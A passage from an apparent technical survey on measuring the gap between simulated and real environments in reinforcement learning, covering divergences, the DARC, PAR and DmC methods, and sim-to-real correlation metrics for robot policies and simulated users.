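Divergences avoid that problem by comparing the probabilities of all next states instead of individual outcomes. If a bridge step has a 1% risk of a fall in the source and a 10% risk in the target, the total variation distance is 0.09.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence has two versions, depending on which environment supplies the average:

KL(target‖source) = 0.90 ln(0.90/0.99) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.01) = 0.144,

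KL(source‖target) = 0.99 ln(0.99/0.90) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.10) = 0.071.

The first version gives more weight to dangers that the simulator underestimates, and it is infinite if the simulated bridge is perfectly safe. An engineer can also use it to estimate how much data is needed to detect the error. Each recorded target step multiplies the odds against the simulator by a typical factor of e^0.144 = 1.155, so 32 bridge steps bring them to about 100 to 1. The second version is infinite if the simulator allows something that cannot happen in the target, such as crossing at a ford that does not exist.

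Computing the Wasserstein distance also requires a distance between the outcomes. If a fallen agent lands three metres below the planks, the Wasserstein distance is 0.09 × 3 = 0.27 metres.

These calculations require the transition probabilities. The engineer can estimate them for the bridge by counting outcomes, because each step has only two possible outcomes and can be repeated. In a log of a robot's joint angles and speeds, hardly any state occurs twice, so the log usually contains only one next state for each state and action. The engineer then has to estimate the distributions, or their ratio, by pooling information from similar states.

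### Data from the wrong places

These measures can detect a mismatch only where there are data. If the target log covers only the road, the simulator matches every transition in it. The replay error, the one-step error and all the divergences are zero, but the policy that takes the bridge still has a performance gap of 0.454. Such logs are likely in practice, because a cautious operator avoids places where a new policy might fail.

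An average over a log that includes the bridge can also be misleading. If 5% of the transitions come from the bridge, where the total variation distance is 0.09, the average over the whole log is only 0.0045. One remedy is to measure the gap separately in each region. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* groups source and target transitions into clusters and estimates a discrepancy for each cluster. In the example, this would separate the bridge from the road.

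The log should therefore cover the states that the new policy visits, which usually means running that policy in the target for at least a few episodes. Even then, some states are scarce because the policy often fails before reaching them. In the target, only 39% of crossings reach the tenth bridge step, compared with 91% in the source. Before running the policy in the target, the engineer can run it in the simulator and check how close its states and actions are to those in the log. Where the log has nothing similar, the gap is unknown and should not count as zero.

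### Estimating the ratio with two classifiers

Eysenbach and colleagues' off-dynamics method, DARC (short for "domain adaptation with rewards from classifiers"), avoids modelling either set of dynamics. It estimates only the logarithm of their ratio for each transition,

Δr(s,a,s') = log P_tar(s'|s,a) − log P_src(s'|s,a).

A classifier trained to tell source transitions from target transitions provides most of this information. If a transition looks more like target data than source data, its next state may be more likely under the target dynamics. But the state and action may also just be more common in the target data. DARC therefore trains a second classifier that receives only s and a, and subtracts its result:

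Δr = log [p(target|s,a,s') / p(source|s,a,s')] − log [p(target|s,a) / p(source|s,a)].

By Bayes' rule, the first term contains both the ratio of the dynamics and the ratio of how often each dataset contains this state and action. The second term contains only the frequency ratio, so subtracting it leaves the ratio of the dynamics.

For example, suppose the data contain 900 source transitions and 100 target transitions from the same bridge step. The agent stays up in 891 of the source transitions and 90 of the target ones. For this outcome, the first classifier's log-odds are ln(90/891) = −2.29. Nearly all of that comes from the larger amount of source data, which accounts for the second classifier's log-odds of ln(100/900) = −2.20. Subtracting the second value from the first leaves −0.095, the correct Δr for staying up. For a fall, the first classifier's log-odds are ln(10/9) = 0.11, so Δr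 is +2.30. In Eysenbach and colleagues' tests, leaving out the second classifier made the policies considerably worse.

The classifiers must also receive the action as input. In one grid world, "up" and "down" had opposite effects in the source and target at one position. When the agent acted at random, each position led to the same mix of next positions in both environments. An earlier method, MATL, whose classifier did not receive the action, therefore could not detect the difference and never solved the task. DARC succeeded in 80% of trials.

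### Using the ratio as a reward

DARC adds Δr to the reward and trains the agent in the source environment. The justification starts from a desired distribution over whole paths, in which a path's probability is proportional to its probability under the target dynamics times e raised to its total reward. The agent's actual paths come from its policy and the source dynamics. Minimising the KL divergence from the actual distribution to the desired one is equivalent to maximising

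E_source [ Σ_t ( r + Δr + entropy of the policy ) ].

The entropy term rewards the agent for varying its actions. Target transitions train the classifiers, and the policy learns only from source transitions.

On the bridge, the correction has a surprising sign. A step that stays up costs the agent 0.095, while a fall earns it 2.30, more than twice the reward for reaching the town. The bonus arises because falls are ten times as likely in the target as in the simulator, and the correction favours whatever the simulator produces too rarely. But falls are rare in the source, so the average correction there is

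0.99 × (−0.095) + 0.01 × 2.30 = −0.071,

which is minus KL(source‖target). This average can never be positive. The exponential of Δr is the ratio P_tar/P_src, whose average under the source cannot exceed 1. The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, so Δr averages zero or less. Actions with mismatched dynamics carry a penalty on average, even though individual outcomes may earn a bonus.

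With discounting and no entropy term, the penalties lower the bridge's value in the source from 0.739 to about 0.11. The agent now takes the road, which is the right choice in the target. But this result depends on the scale of the rewards. If the reward for reaching the town were 100 instead of 1, the penalties would still lower the bridge's value by about 0.6. The bridge would then be worth 73.3 and the road 66.8, so the agent would return to the bridge. Eysenbach and colleagues mention that the weight on Δr could be adjusted, but leave this to future work.

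The correction can also discourage a good choice. If the bridge's risk is 10% in the simulator but only 1% in the target, the correction still averages −0.144 per step, which makes an agent that already avoids the bridge even less likely to try it.

### The support assumption and the guarantee

DARC's theory relies on the support condition described earlier. Eysenbach and colleagues explain that without it, the best target policy might depend on behaviour the agent can't practise. This is a serious problem if the simulator lacks a useful route such as the ford, because no change in the reward can teach the agent to use it. A missing danger does less harm because the penalty can remain. If the simulated bridge were perfectly safe, the agent would stay up on every step and receive a correction of ln(0.90/1) = −0.105 each time. In *Policy Learning for Off-Dynamics RL with Deficient Support*,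 Van, Tran and Gupta (2024) drop the requirement and instead extend the range of source transitions towards those of the target.

The guarantee for DARC's policy is

J_tar(π_DARC) ≥ J_tar(π*) − 4 R_max √(ε/2),

where both returns include the entropy term, R_max is the largest possible return of any path, and ε is a limit on the KL divergence added up along a policy's path in the source. The proof first shows that maximising the corrected reward is equivalent to maximising the ordinary reward among policies that stay within some limit ε. The returns of each such policy in the two environments differ by at most 2R_max√(ε/2). Comparing DARC's policy with the best target policy π* involves two of these differences, which gives the factor of 4.

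The theorem assumes that π*'s returns in the two environments differ by at most 2R_max√(ε/2), but the proof requires the stronger condition that π* stays within the divergence limit. Suppose the best route crosses the left-hand planks in the simulator and the equally safe right-hand planks in the target. Its returns are identical in both, so it satisfies the stated assumption, but its divergence is infinite, and DARC would steer the agent away from it. Xu and colleagues demonstrated this kind of failure in the grid world they built to compare DARC with VGDF.

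The bound is also very loose. It guarantees a regret below 5% of R_max only if ε is below about 0.0003, but a single bridge step contributes 0.071. And the engineer cannot set ε in advance, because the proof shows only that a suitable value exists.

### What DARC's experiments found

Eysenbach and colleagues tested DARC on a simulated arm with seven joints, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah and a four-legged robot called Ant. Each robot worked normally in the source. In the target, the researchers cut all torque to the joint whose loss did the most damage to a policy trained in the source. In a fourth task, HalfCheetah earned reward for running in either direction. Running backwards was easier to learn, but the target had a wall about three metres behind the starting point.

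On all four tasks, a policy trained in the source without any correction did much worse than one trained in the target. On three, DARC matched or exceeded the final performance of training in the target, using a fifth to a tenth as much target experience. Weighting source transitions by the ratio worked less well than adding its logarithm to the reward. Each task had only three random seeds. Ordinary fine-tuning in the target did about as well as DARC on the arm and on HalfCheetah with the broken joint, so the clearest evidence for DARC comes from the other two tasks.

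The wall violates the support assumption because the robot can bounce off it only in the target. DARC's success there is consistent with the calculation for the perfectly safe bridge. A simulated robot that runs through the wall's position makes transitions that are impossible in the target, and the classifiers can penalise these even though no bounces occur in simulation.

A safeguard missing from the target is another danger of this kind. In a further experiment, a humanoid trained in episodes that always lasted 300 steps, but in the target, a fall ended the episode. The task gave no reward, so the robot learned only from DARC's correction. It learned to stay on its feet for nearly the whole episode, while robots trained without the correction fell immediately.

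Eysenbach and colleagues also recorded Δr while training on the arm with the broken joint. For the first 100,000 steps, they trained the agent in the source without adding Δr to the reward. The average Δr fell steadily, which indicates that the agent was learning to rely on the joint that would not work in the target. Once they added Δr to the reward, the average Δr rose, reaching about zero after roughly a million steps. The agent's reward in the target began to increase only after this change. This is direct evidence that ordinary training can move a policy towards transitions that differ between source and target, and an engineer could treat a falling Δr as a warning during training.

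Δr is a less reliable measure once the agent trains on it, because the agent may find transitions on which the classifiers are inaccurate. A value of zero then shows only that these classifiers can't distinguish the agent's source transitions from target transitions. In this experiment, the rising reward in the target environment is independent evidence of improvement. Without that evidence, an engineer could test the final policy's transitions with newly trained classifiers.

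The method needs source dynamics that are random enough for the ratio to be informative, which may require adding noise to the simulator. It also needs enough target data to train the classifiers. Eysenbach and colleagues added noise to the classifiers' inputs to prevent them from memorising the few target transitions, but too little or too much noise made the policy worse.

When Van, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained such classifiers for *DmC* on recorded data from Ant, the classifiers gave nearly the same probability for every source transition, and the corrections were close to zero. Corrections this small can mean that the environments are similar or that the classifiers are uninformative, because two classifiers that ignore their inputs and output only the proportion of target data produce Δr = 0 however large the gap is. Before trusting a small estimate, an engineer should check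 whether the classifiers can detect a known difference, such as one introduced on purpose into a copy of the simulator.

### Distances in a learned representation

PAR, from *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation by Capturing Representation Mismatch* (2024), replaces the classifiers with a prediction error. It trains two networks on target data alone. One, f, turns a state into a list of numbers, its representation. The other, g, predicts the next state's representation from the current one and the action. PAR then applies both networks to source transitions and changes the reward to

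r − β [g(f(s),a) − f(s')]²,

where β sets the size of the penalty. If the source transition follows the target dynamics, the prediction should be good and the penalty small.

This is a one-step prediction error between representations, except that a model of the target now predicts the source. A representation can in principle leave out irrelevant details, but its units have no physical meaning. The best β differed between tasks, and users have to set it by hand. A source state may also get a large penalty merely because the networks were trained on nothing like it in the target data.

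Randomness causes a more basic problem. On the bridge, let f be 1 for staying up and 0 for a fall. A network trained on target data learns to predict 0.90, so the squared error is 0.01 for a source step that stays up and 0.81 for a fall. The average error is 0.018 in the simulator with a 1% risk of falling and 0.09 in a simulator with the correct 10% risk, so the accurate simulator receives five times the penalty. PAR's theory assumes that each state and action corresponds to a single representation. *DADiff* (2026) found that PAR performed worse in environments with added randomness and attributed the decline to this assumption. DARC, by contrast, needs a source with some randomness, so the two methods suit different simulators.

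The PAR experiments used simulated robots with deterministic dynamics and ran for a million steps in the source environment and 100,000 in the target. PAR had the best returns on six of eight tasks. Its penalty started high and settled at a small value, while DARC's approached zero on one task and grew on another. The paper argues from these trends that PAR's penalties are more appropriate. PAR's higher returns support that view, but the trends themselves do not, because a penalty should grow if the policy is moving into mismatched states. The experiments did not compare either penalty with the true gap, although this was possible because both environments were simulated.

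In *Contrastive Representation for Data Filtering in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wen, Bai and colleagues (2024) learn the representation with a contrastive objective, which trains a network to tell matching samples from mismatched ones. In *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lin and Sun (2025) train one encoder for the simulator and another for the real environment, then learn a mapping between their outputs and use it to measure the gap. Gap measurements like this are hard to compare across training runs because the encoders can stretch or shrink the shared space.

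### Nearest neighbours

With only a few thousand target transitions, a measure that needs no training has obvious advantages. DmC, the method of Van and colleagues, joins s, a and s' into one long vector x. For each source transition it finds the distance ν_tar to the k-th nearest target transition and the distance ν_src to the k-th nearest other source transition, with k = 5 by default. The score is

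ρ(x) = log ν_tar(x) − log ν_src(x).

A high score means that the surroundings of x contain plenty of source data but little target data. The density of data around a point is roughly proportional to k divided by the number of transitions and by ν^d, where d is the length of the vector. The ratio of the two densities therefore gives an estimate of the KL divergence,

(1/N) Σ_i log [ M ν_tar(x_i)^d / ((N−1) ν_src(x_i)^d) ],

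for N source and M target transitions. Scoring a million source transitions against 5,000 target ones took less than a minute.

Van and colleagues describe this as the divergence between the source and target dynamics. It is actually the divergence between the distributions of whole transitions, which also depends on where people collected the data. Suppose the bridge has the same risk in both environments, but half of the source data and only a tenth of the target data come from there. The divergence between the datasets is then

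0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.51,

although the dynamics gap is zero. The actual gap in the bridge example would add only 0.5 × 0.071 = 0.036. DARC's second classifier removes exactly this effect of data collection. An engineer could do the same here by subtracting a nearest-neighbour estimate based on s and a alone, though the difference between two noisy estimates is noisier still.

*Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation with Optimal Transport and Dataset Constraint* (Lyu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents OTDF, which matches source transitions to target ones using optimal transport, the calculation behind the Wasserstein distance. OTDF also compares whole transitions, so it has the same weakness.

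Van and colleagues tested their nearest-neighbour score by replacing it with a classifier's score and keeping the rest of their method the same. With changed gravity and 5,000 target transitions, nearest neighbours led to much better policies for Ant. On a scale where an expert scores 100, these policies scored 56.9, 47.5 and 36.1 with three target datasets, compared with 31.5, 15.0 and 19.2 for the classifier. The results were nearly equal on two datasets for a walking robot. On a third, the comparison lists 59.2 for the classifier and 52.9 for nearest neighbours, but the paper's main results list 59.2 for nearest neighbours, so the two numbers may have been swapped. The experiment shows that the score is useful for choosing training data when target data are scarce. It doesn't establish that the score measures the dynamics gap accurately, because preferring source data that resemble the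 target recordings may help for other reasons.

### Equal gaps with unequal losses

Even exact measurements would not determine how much return a policy loses. The table gives the divergences for a single bridge step in five cases with the same road, along with the regret of the agent trained in the source.

| Risk per step in the source | Risk per step in the target | Total variation | KL(target‖source) | KL(source‖target) | Regret in the target |
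|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.144 | 0.071 | 0.383 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.09 | 0.071 | 0.144 | 0.071 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.09 | 0.037 | 0.031 | 0 |
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 | Infinite | 0.105 | 0.383 |
| 1%, left-hand planks | 1%, right-hand planks | 0.99 | Infinite | Infinite | 0 |

The first three rows have the same total variation distance but very different regrets. In the third, the bridge already looks worse than the road in the simulator, so underestimating its risk doesn't change which route the agent chooses. The last row has the largest gap by every measure but no regret. A single-step measure doesn't account for the alternatives to a policy or whether the agent can recover from a bad step. Weighting each mismatch by its effect on later value, as the exact formula for the performance gap does, would remove the false alarm about the planks, but it requires a value function that is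 accurate in the relevant states.

A simulator that fits the data better can produce a worse controller. Aljalbout and colleagues describe work by Guzman and colleagues, who adjusted the physical parameters of a simulator that a controller used for planning. The controller did better with parameters chosen for its performance than with the parameters most likely to be correct.

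## Measuring the gap from how policies perform

An engineer can directly measure how much return a policy loses in deployment by running it in both environments. Replay errors and divergences describe recorded runs or single steps and don't measure this loss. Real runs are slow and expensive, so most comparisons of return between the two environments use a handful of policies with a few dozen runs each.

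### Predicting a score and choosing a policy

Suppose the engineer sets up the same n starting situations in the simulator and in reality. Let x_i be 1 if the policy succeeds from start i in the simulator and 0 if it fails, and let y_i be the same for the real run. The paired performance gap is

(1/n) Σ_i (x_i − y_i).

The gap is signed, so a positive value means the simulator overestimates the policy's performance. Using the same starting positions in both environments prevents easier starts in one from being mistaken for a gap.

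With several policies, the engineer can also ask whether the simulated scores rise and fall with the real ones. Kadian, Truong and colleagues proposed the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient for this purpose in *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2020). If S_i and R_i are the simulated and real scores of policy i, and S̄ and R̄ are their averages over the policies, it is the ordinary Pearson correlation,

r = Σ_i (S_i − S̄)(R_i − R̄) / √( Σ_i (S_i − S̄)² · Σ_i (R_i − R̄)² ).

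Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to the policies' ranks. Neither takes account of how much a wrong ranking costs. Li, Hsu and colleagues added a measure that does in their 2024 paper on SIMPLER, a set of simulated tests for robot arms. Their mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) finds, for each policy, the largest real difference between it and any policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages over the N policies:

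MMRV = (1/N) Σ_i max_j |R_i − R_j| · [1 if the simulator orders i and j wrongly, otherwise 0].

Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 60% and 50% of real runs. The table compares two simulators.

| Simulator | Simulated success | Average size of the gap | Pearson | Spearman | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 50%, 30%, 20% | 30 points | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Close | 80%, 50%, 60% | 7 points | 0.79 | 0.5 | 0.07 |

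The harsh simulator is useless for predicting how often the robot will succeed, but it identifies the right policy every time. The close simulator predicts scores much better but puts the two weaker policies in the wrong order. Pearson correlation is unaffected by a constant offset or a stretching of the scale, so a high correlation helps to predict a score only after the engineer has fitted a line to some real results.

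In the bridge example, the bridge policy has a value of 0.739 in the simulator and a true value of 0.285, while the road policy has a value of 0.668 in both. The gaps are 0.454 and 0, r is −1, and MMRV is 0.383, which equals the regret. With more than two policies, MMRV also counts ranking errors involving policies that nobody would choose, but it still puts an upper bound on the regret. If the policy with the highest simulated value is not the best real policy, the simulator ranks those two in the wrong order, so each has a violation at least as large as the regret. The regret from picking the policy with the highest simulated value among N tested policies is therefore at most N/2 times MMRV.

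### What twenty real runs can establish

Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of a very large number of simulated runs and in 14 of 20 real ones. The observed gap is 20 points, but the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval for the real success rate runs from 46% to 88%. Its lower end is the rate at which 14 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which 14 or fewer would. The corresponding interval for the gap is 2 to 44 points. With one more real success, the interval for the real rate would run from 51% to 91% and include the simulated rate. Estimating a real rate near 70% to within five points takes about 320 real runs.

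Ranking policies has the same problem. If two policies have true success rates of 70% and 60%, and each gets 20 real runs, the worse one scores higher about a fifth of the time and ties about a tenth of the time. When the worse one scores higher, even a perfect simulator's ranking would look wrong.

Simulated runs can make up for some of the missing real ones. The engineer runs n matched pairs and a much larger number of simulated runs from other starts, then estimates the real success rate as

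ȳ − λ(x̄ − X̄),

where ȳ and x̄ are the real and simulated success rates over the matched starts, X̄ is the simulated rate over the large set, and λ is a weight. If the matched starts happened to be easy, the simulator shows it, and the formula lowers the estimate accordingly. The simulator doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. With the best λ and unlimited simulated runs, the variance of the estimate falls by the factor 1 − c², where c is the correlation between the simulated and real outcomes of matched runs.

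With rates of 90% and 70%, c is at most 0.51, which it reaches when every start that succeeds in reality also succeeds in the simulator. Twenty matched pairs then give about as precise an estimate as 27 real runs alone. Badithela and colleagues (2025) used this principle in a method called SureSim, whose confidence intervals remain valid for small samples. They reported that it reduced the number of real runs needed by 20–25%.

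The correlation c is calculated from individual runs of one policy, whereas r is calculated from the average scores of several policies. On the bridge, falls in the two environments are random and independent, so c is zero. Simulated crossings therefore can't improve the estimate of how often agents fall on the real bridge, however many are run.

### The spread of the tested policies

Both the simulator and the choice of policies affect r. Suppose a simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points and are unrelated to how good the policies are. If the policies' real success rates have a standard deviation of 30 points, r is about 0.95. If the success rates' standard deviation is 5 points, the same simulator has an r of about 0.45. An engineer choosing between several good policies needs the correlation among policies of similar quality, which is usually lower.

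In *DREAM*, Sato, Matsushima and colleagues (2026) built a simulator from a short video of a robot's workspace and tested three kinds of policy on two tasks, putting a block into a bowl and packing fruit onto a plate. Two of the policies started from pretrained models, and the team trained the third from scratch to widen the range of performance. With 15 trials per policy and task, r was 0.98 and 0.99 on the two tasks and MMRV was zero, but success rates were mostly 7 to 14 points lower in simulation than in reality.

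These figures are excellent, but they come from only three policies. Three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed scores give a correlation of at least 0.98 about 6% of the time, and a random ordering of three policies is right one time in six. The usual confidence interval for a correlation can't be computed for three policies, because its width depends on 1/√(N−3). The consistent underestimate is still useful, because an engineer could correct for it after measuring it in a few real runs.

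### What correlation studies of robot simulators have found

Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, tested which parts of a simulator matter. Their simulator used Gaussian splatting, which renders a scene from many small coloured blobs fitted to photographs. It modelled objects as masses and springs, with stiffness fitted to a video of a person handling the real object. Four kinds of policy, saved at several stages of training, had to pack a plush toy into a box, thread a rope through a clip and push a T-shaped block into place. Operators ran each saved policy 16 to 27 times in the real world from fixed starting positions, which they reproduced by overlaying the simulated scene on the live camera image.

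The table gives Pearson correlations for the full simulator, for two deliberately worsened versions, and for IsaacLab, a general-purpose simulator from NVIDIA. It has no IsaacLab result for the plush toy because IsaacLab could not simulate the toy stably enough.

| Task | IsaacLab | Full simulator | Colours left uncorrected | Physics left unfitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy packing | – | 0.944 | 0.805 | 0.694 |
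| Rope routing | 0.237 | 0.901 | 0.714 | 0.832 |
| T-block pushing | 0.649 | 0.915 | 0.529 | 0.905 |

The worsened versions support more accurate dynamics as the explanation for the large advantage over IsaacLab with the plush toy, but not with the T-block. Giving the block the wrong friction hardly changed the correlation and slightly improved MMRV, from 0.108 to 0.100. Leaving a phone camera's colours in the images did far more damage. A low correlation can therefore come from the cameras alone, and a simulator with wrong dynamics can still produce a high one.

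The simulator also helped show when to stop training. On toy packing, one policy's success rate peaked after 5,000 training iterations and had dropped sharply by 7,000, both in the simulator and on the robot. But 8 successes in 16 runs are compatible with any true success rate between 25% and 75%, so smaller differences between saved policies are weak evidence that one is better.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators using the same five vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The study covers nine tabletop tasks, with 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. It varies the scene's appearance and layout, the wording of the instruction, and the objects. The last column of the table, derived from the published rankings, shows how many times the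 simulator's top policy was also the best on the real robot.

| Simulator | Average Spearman | Average MMRV | Best real policy identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.700 | 0.030 | 3 of 4 kinds of change |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.060 | 3 of 4 |
| SIMPLER | 0.400 | 0.128 | 2 of 3 |

REALM has the best averages, but it and VLA-Arena both ranked the policy π0.5 first every time. Always picking π0.5 without any simulator would have been right just as often, three times out of four. When the appearance of the scene changed, SIMPLER ranked the right policy first and REALM did not, although SIMPLER's MMRV was more than twice as high (0.102 against 0.046). By the bound above, REALM's mistake lowered success by at most 11.5 points. Measures such as MMRV summarise a whole ranking, so the regret of the top choice is more relevant to an engineer who will deploy only that policy.

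Five policies are also a small sample, since a random ordering of them would reach a Spearman correlation of 0.7 or more 12% of the time. REALM's highest Pearson correlation, 0.882 for unfamiliar objects, has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.99. Each policy had 45 real runs for each kind of change, five on each of nine tasks, so each success rate has a margin of error of around 15 percentage points.

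The study also checks whether policies fail for the same reasons in both environments. For each policy, it scores the most damaging kind of change 1 and the least damaging 0. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects averaged 1.000, layout 0.679, wording 0.241 and appearance 0.008. In REALM, unfamiliar objects were also the most damaging change and appearance the least. In VLA-Arena, layout was the most damaging and unfamiliar objects averaged only 0.297, so a developer who trusted it would have worked on the wrong weakness. The study reports that simulators that rank policies more accurately also reproduce these weaknesses better, but with only three simulators, this evidence is at most suggestive.

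### A correlation across tasks

X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) uses r for a different comparison. It correlates the simulated and real success rates of one policy, trained only on real data, across tasks. On five general tasks, such as sorting blocks by colour, r is 0.96. Adding three tasks that need precision lowers it to 0.74. The 0.84 in the report's summary is for a score that gives credit for partly finished tasks. This correlation measures how well simulation predicts which tasks are hard for the policy. Because it covers only one policy, it can't show whether simulation predicts which of two policies is better.

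With so few tasks, the drop could also be due to chance. The 95% interval runs from 0.51 to nearly 1 for the five tasks and from 0.07 to 0.95 for all eight. The recordings are more convincing evidence than the coefficients. Success rates for putting a spoon in a bowl were fairly close, at 100% in real runs and 80% in simulated ones, but the real robot picked up the spoon at the first attempt, while the simulated one needed about ten in nearly every episode. For putting a pair of glasses on a shelf, the success rate was 70% in real runs and zero in simulated ones. A failed placement could fold the glasses' legs, and the policy had never learned to deal with folded glasses.

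The same weakness in simulated grasping thus made a difference of 20 points where the robot could try again and 70 points where it could not, as on the bridge. X Square Robot had already tuned the simulated arm to follow recorded commands to within millimetres of the real one, so this simulator would have done well on the replay test from the previous section. Replaying free arm movements tests the motors and their controller, whereas the mismatch appeared when the gripper touched something.

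### Why a predictive simulator may still be unsafe to train in

Nearly all the policies in these studies learned from demonstrations on real robots, so they had no opportunity to learn to exploit the simulator's errors. Reinforcement learning in the simulator can teach a policy to exploit them, as the sections on exploitation described, so the correlations may not hold for policies trained that way.

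In the bridge example, suppose an engineer tests three agents that all take the road but walk at different speeds, reaching the town in 20, 25 and 30 steps. Their values are 0.668, 0.603 and 0.545 in both environments, so the gaps are zero, r is 1 and MMRV is 0. But a new agent trained in this simulator finds the bridge, and its value drops by 0.454 on transfer.

Kadian and colleagues ran nine robot navigation models in a scanned virtual replica of their laboratory and in the laboratory itself. Success in the two settings had a correlation of only 0.18. In simulation, the models had learned to take shortcuts by sliding along walls after a collision, which a real robot cannot do. After the researchers changed the simulator's settings, the correlation rose to 0.844. A test with policies that had never learned to slide might have missed this flaw in the simulator.

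Only a few of the recent studies use the simulator they judge to improve the policy. In *Contact-Anchored Policies*, Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) used a fast, visually crude simulator called EgoGym to help develop a policy for picking up objects. They trained the policy on human demonstrations and used the simulator to find failures and revise the training data. In simulation, for example, the gripper failed to lift objects far enough, so the team removed recorded frames in which nothing moved. An evaluator who did not know the simulated results then tested four versions on a real robot, with 250 runs for each, and the real success rates closely followed the simulated ones.

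This is better evidence than a correlation among fixed policies, because the developers had used the simulator's scores to choose between revisions. The optimisation pressure was still mild, since people chose among a few revisions, whereas a reinforcement learning algorithm makes millions of small adjustments to raise its score. Cui and colleagues warn that even minor differences from reality can make a simulated score hard to optimise against, and they generate new scenes procedurally to make overfitting difficult.

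*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* reports the effect of training policies on demonstrations in the simulator used to evaluate them. With a little of this training in REALM, the average Spearman correlation between simulated and real results rose from 0.700 to 0.875. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the policies' pattern of weaknesses in simulation matched the real one less closely than with none. The paper's explanation is that the policies overfit to the simulator's narrow conditions. Some policies did worse on particular tasks after the training that improved the correlation, so training that makes a simulator better at predicting real results does not always improve the policies.

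Two other simulators have been used both to evaluate policies and to produce training data. Wang and colleagues ran policies trained on real data inside their learned world model and on the robot, from 20 starting positions for each of four tasks. The scores correlated strongly, though those from the world model were slightly too high on three tasks. When they trained policies on demonstrations that people had recorded inside the world model, one type of policy scored 87.9%, close to the 90.3% it reached with real demonstrations, but π0.5 scored 73.1% instead of 88.8%. Sato and colleagues found that training on 1,000 demonstrations generated in their simulator usually gave better results than training on 100 real ones. The exception was SmolVLA, a small model, which packed the fruit in 1 of 15 trials instead of 4. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it occurred on the task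 where r was 0.99.

These policies were all trained by imitation. To check whether a simulator is safe for reinforcement learning, an engineer has to include policies trained in it by reinforcement learning in the comparison, preferably saved at several points during training. If the simulated score keeps rising after the real one has stopped, the correlation found among early policies doesn't hold for later ones.

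### Simulated users

Text conversations don't involve cameras, which complicate every robot comparison. When researchers replace a simulated customer with a person and keep the agent, tasks and automatic scoring the same, any change in the success rate comes from how the user responds, which is the transition function in this setting.

Zhou and colleagues made this replacement in a study with 451 people, 165 customer-service tasks and 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users, a gap of up to 14 points. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models than with people, but lower with the four models specialised in imitating users, probably because those four were bad at following the instructions for their roles.

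A simulated user can resemble people without predicting the agent's success. To measure how well simulated users predict success, Zhou and colleagues grouped tasks by difficulty, took the absolute difference between the agent's success rates with simulated and real users in each group, and averaged those differences. GPT-4o had the smallest error, 0.096, close to the 0.081 between different groups of people, but DeepSeek-V3.1 was the most humanlike on the study's overall index. In a trial on 50 tasks, a prompt written to correct the known differences between simulated and real users raised the error from 0.18 to 0.29.

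*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that results also depend on which model simulates the user. The same agent succeeded in 67.0% of retail tasks with one model as the user and in 75.9% with another. The researchers then chose 18 tasks on which the agent's success rate with a simulated user ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, and had people in four countries attempt them.

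With participants from the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, about 5 points below the simulated average, which was 50% by construction. This overall gap was smaller than the average error across difficulty levels, 15.1 points, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. On tasks the agent always failed in simulation, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time, and on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time.

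Part of the error on the hardest tasks may come from how the researchers selected them. Each task had five simulated runs, and a task with a true simulated success rate of 20% has about a one-in-three chance of failure in all five. Some of the "impossible" tasks would probably have had occasional successes in further simulated runs. Selection can't explain the result at 60%, where it would if anything have pushed the rate up towards the benchmark's average.

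The study also shows that the target environment differs between groups of real users. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of attempts by Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second. A simulator checked against one population may therefore be considerably less accurate for another.

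Both studies test simulated users as a way to evaluate agents. No agent was trained on them, so we can't tell from the results what one would have learned. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi and Goldman (2026) warn that optimising an agent to please unrealistic users could harm its performance with real ones, and they list training on simulated users and then measuring performance in the real world as future work. Suh and colleagues did this in the experiment described at the start, and only the simulator fitted to real users' messages produced an assistant that people preferred to the untrained one.

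An agent's behaviour also changes during training, so its simulated user must respond plausibly to behaviour that no recorded user has encountered. To test this, Meshi and Goldman collected over 4,000 shopping conversations in which people dealt with either a helpful assistant or a deliberately bad one. They then fitted simulated users only to the conversations with the helpful assistant and tested them with the bad one. A model given only a written description of its role stayed polite and patient. The models that had learned from real conversations became more frustrated and rejected more suggestions, as people had done, although a classifier could still tell nearly all of their conversations from human ones.

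## Experiments between pairs of simulated environments

Nobody knows a physical robot's exact transition dynamics, so when a policy fails on one, the cause could be friction, delay, the camera or all three. Many researchers therefore study transfer between two simulated environments. They copy the source environment, change one property and use the copy as the target, so they know the exact gap and can vary it without changing anything else. *RIFT* (2026), for example, halves gravity by changing one number in a configuration file. Researchers can also train an expert directly in the target to estimate what return is possible there.

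### The ODRL benchmark

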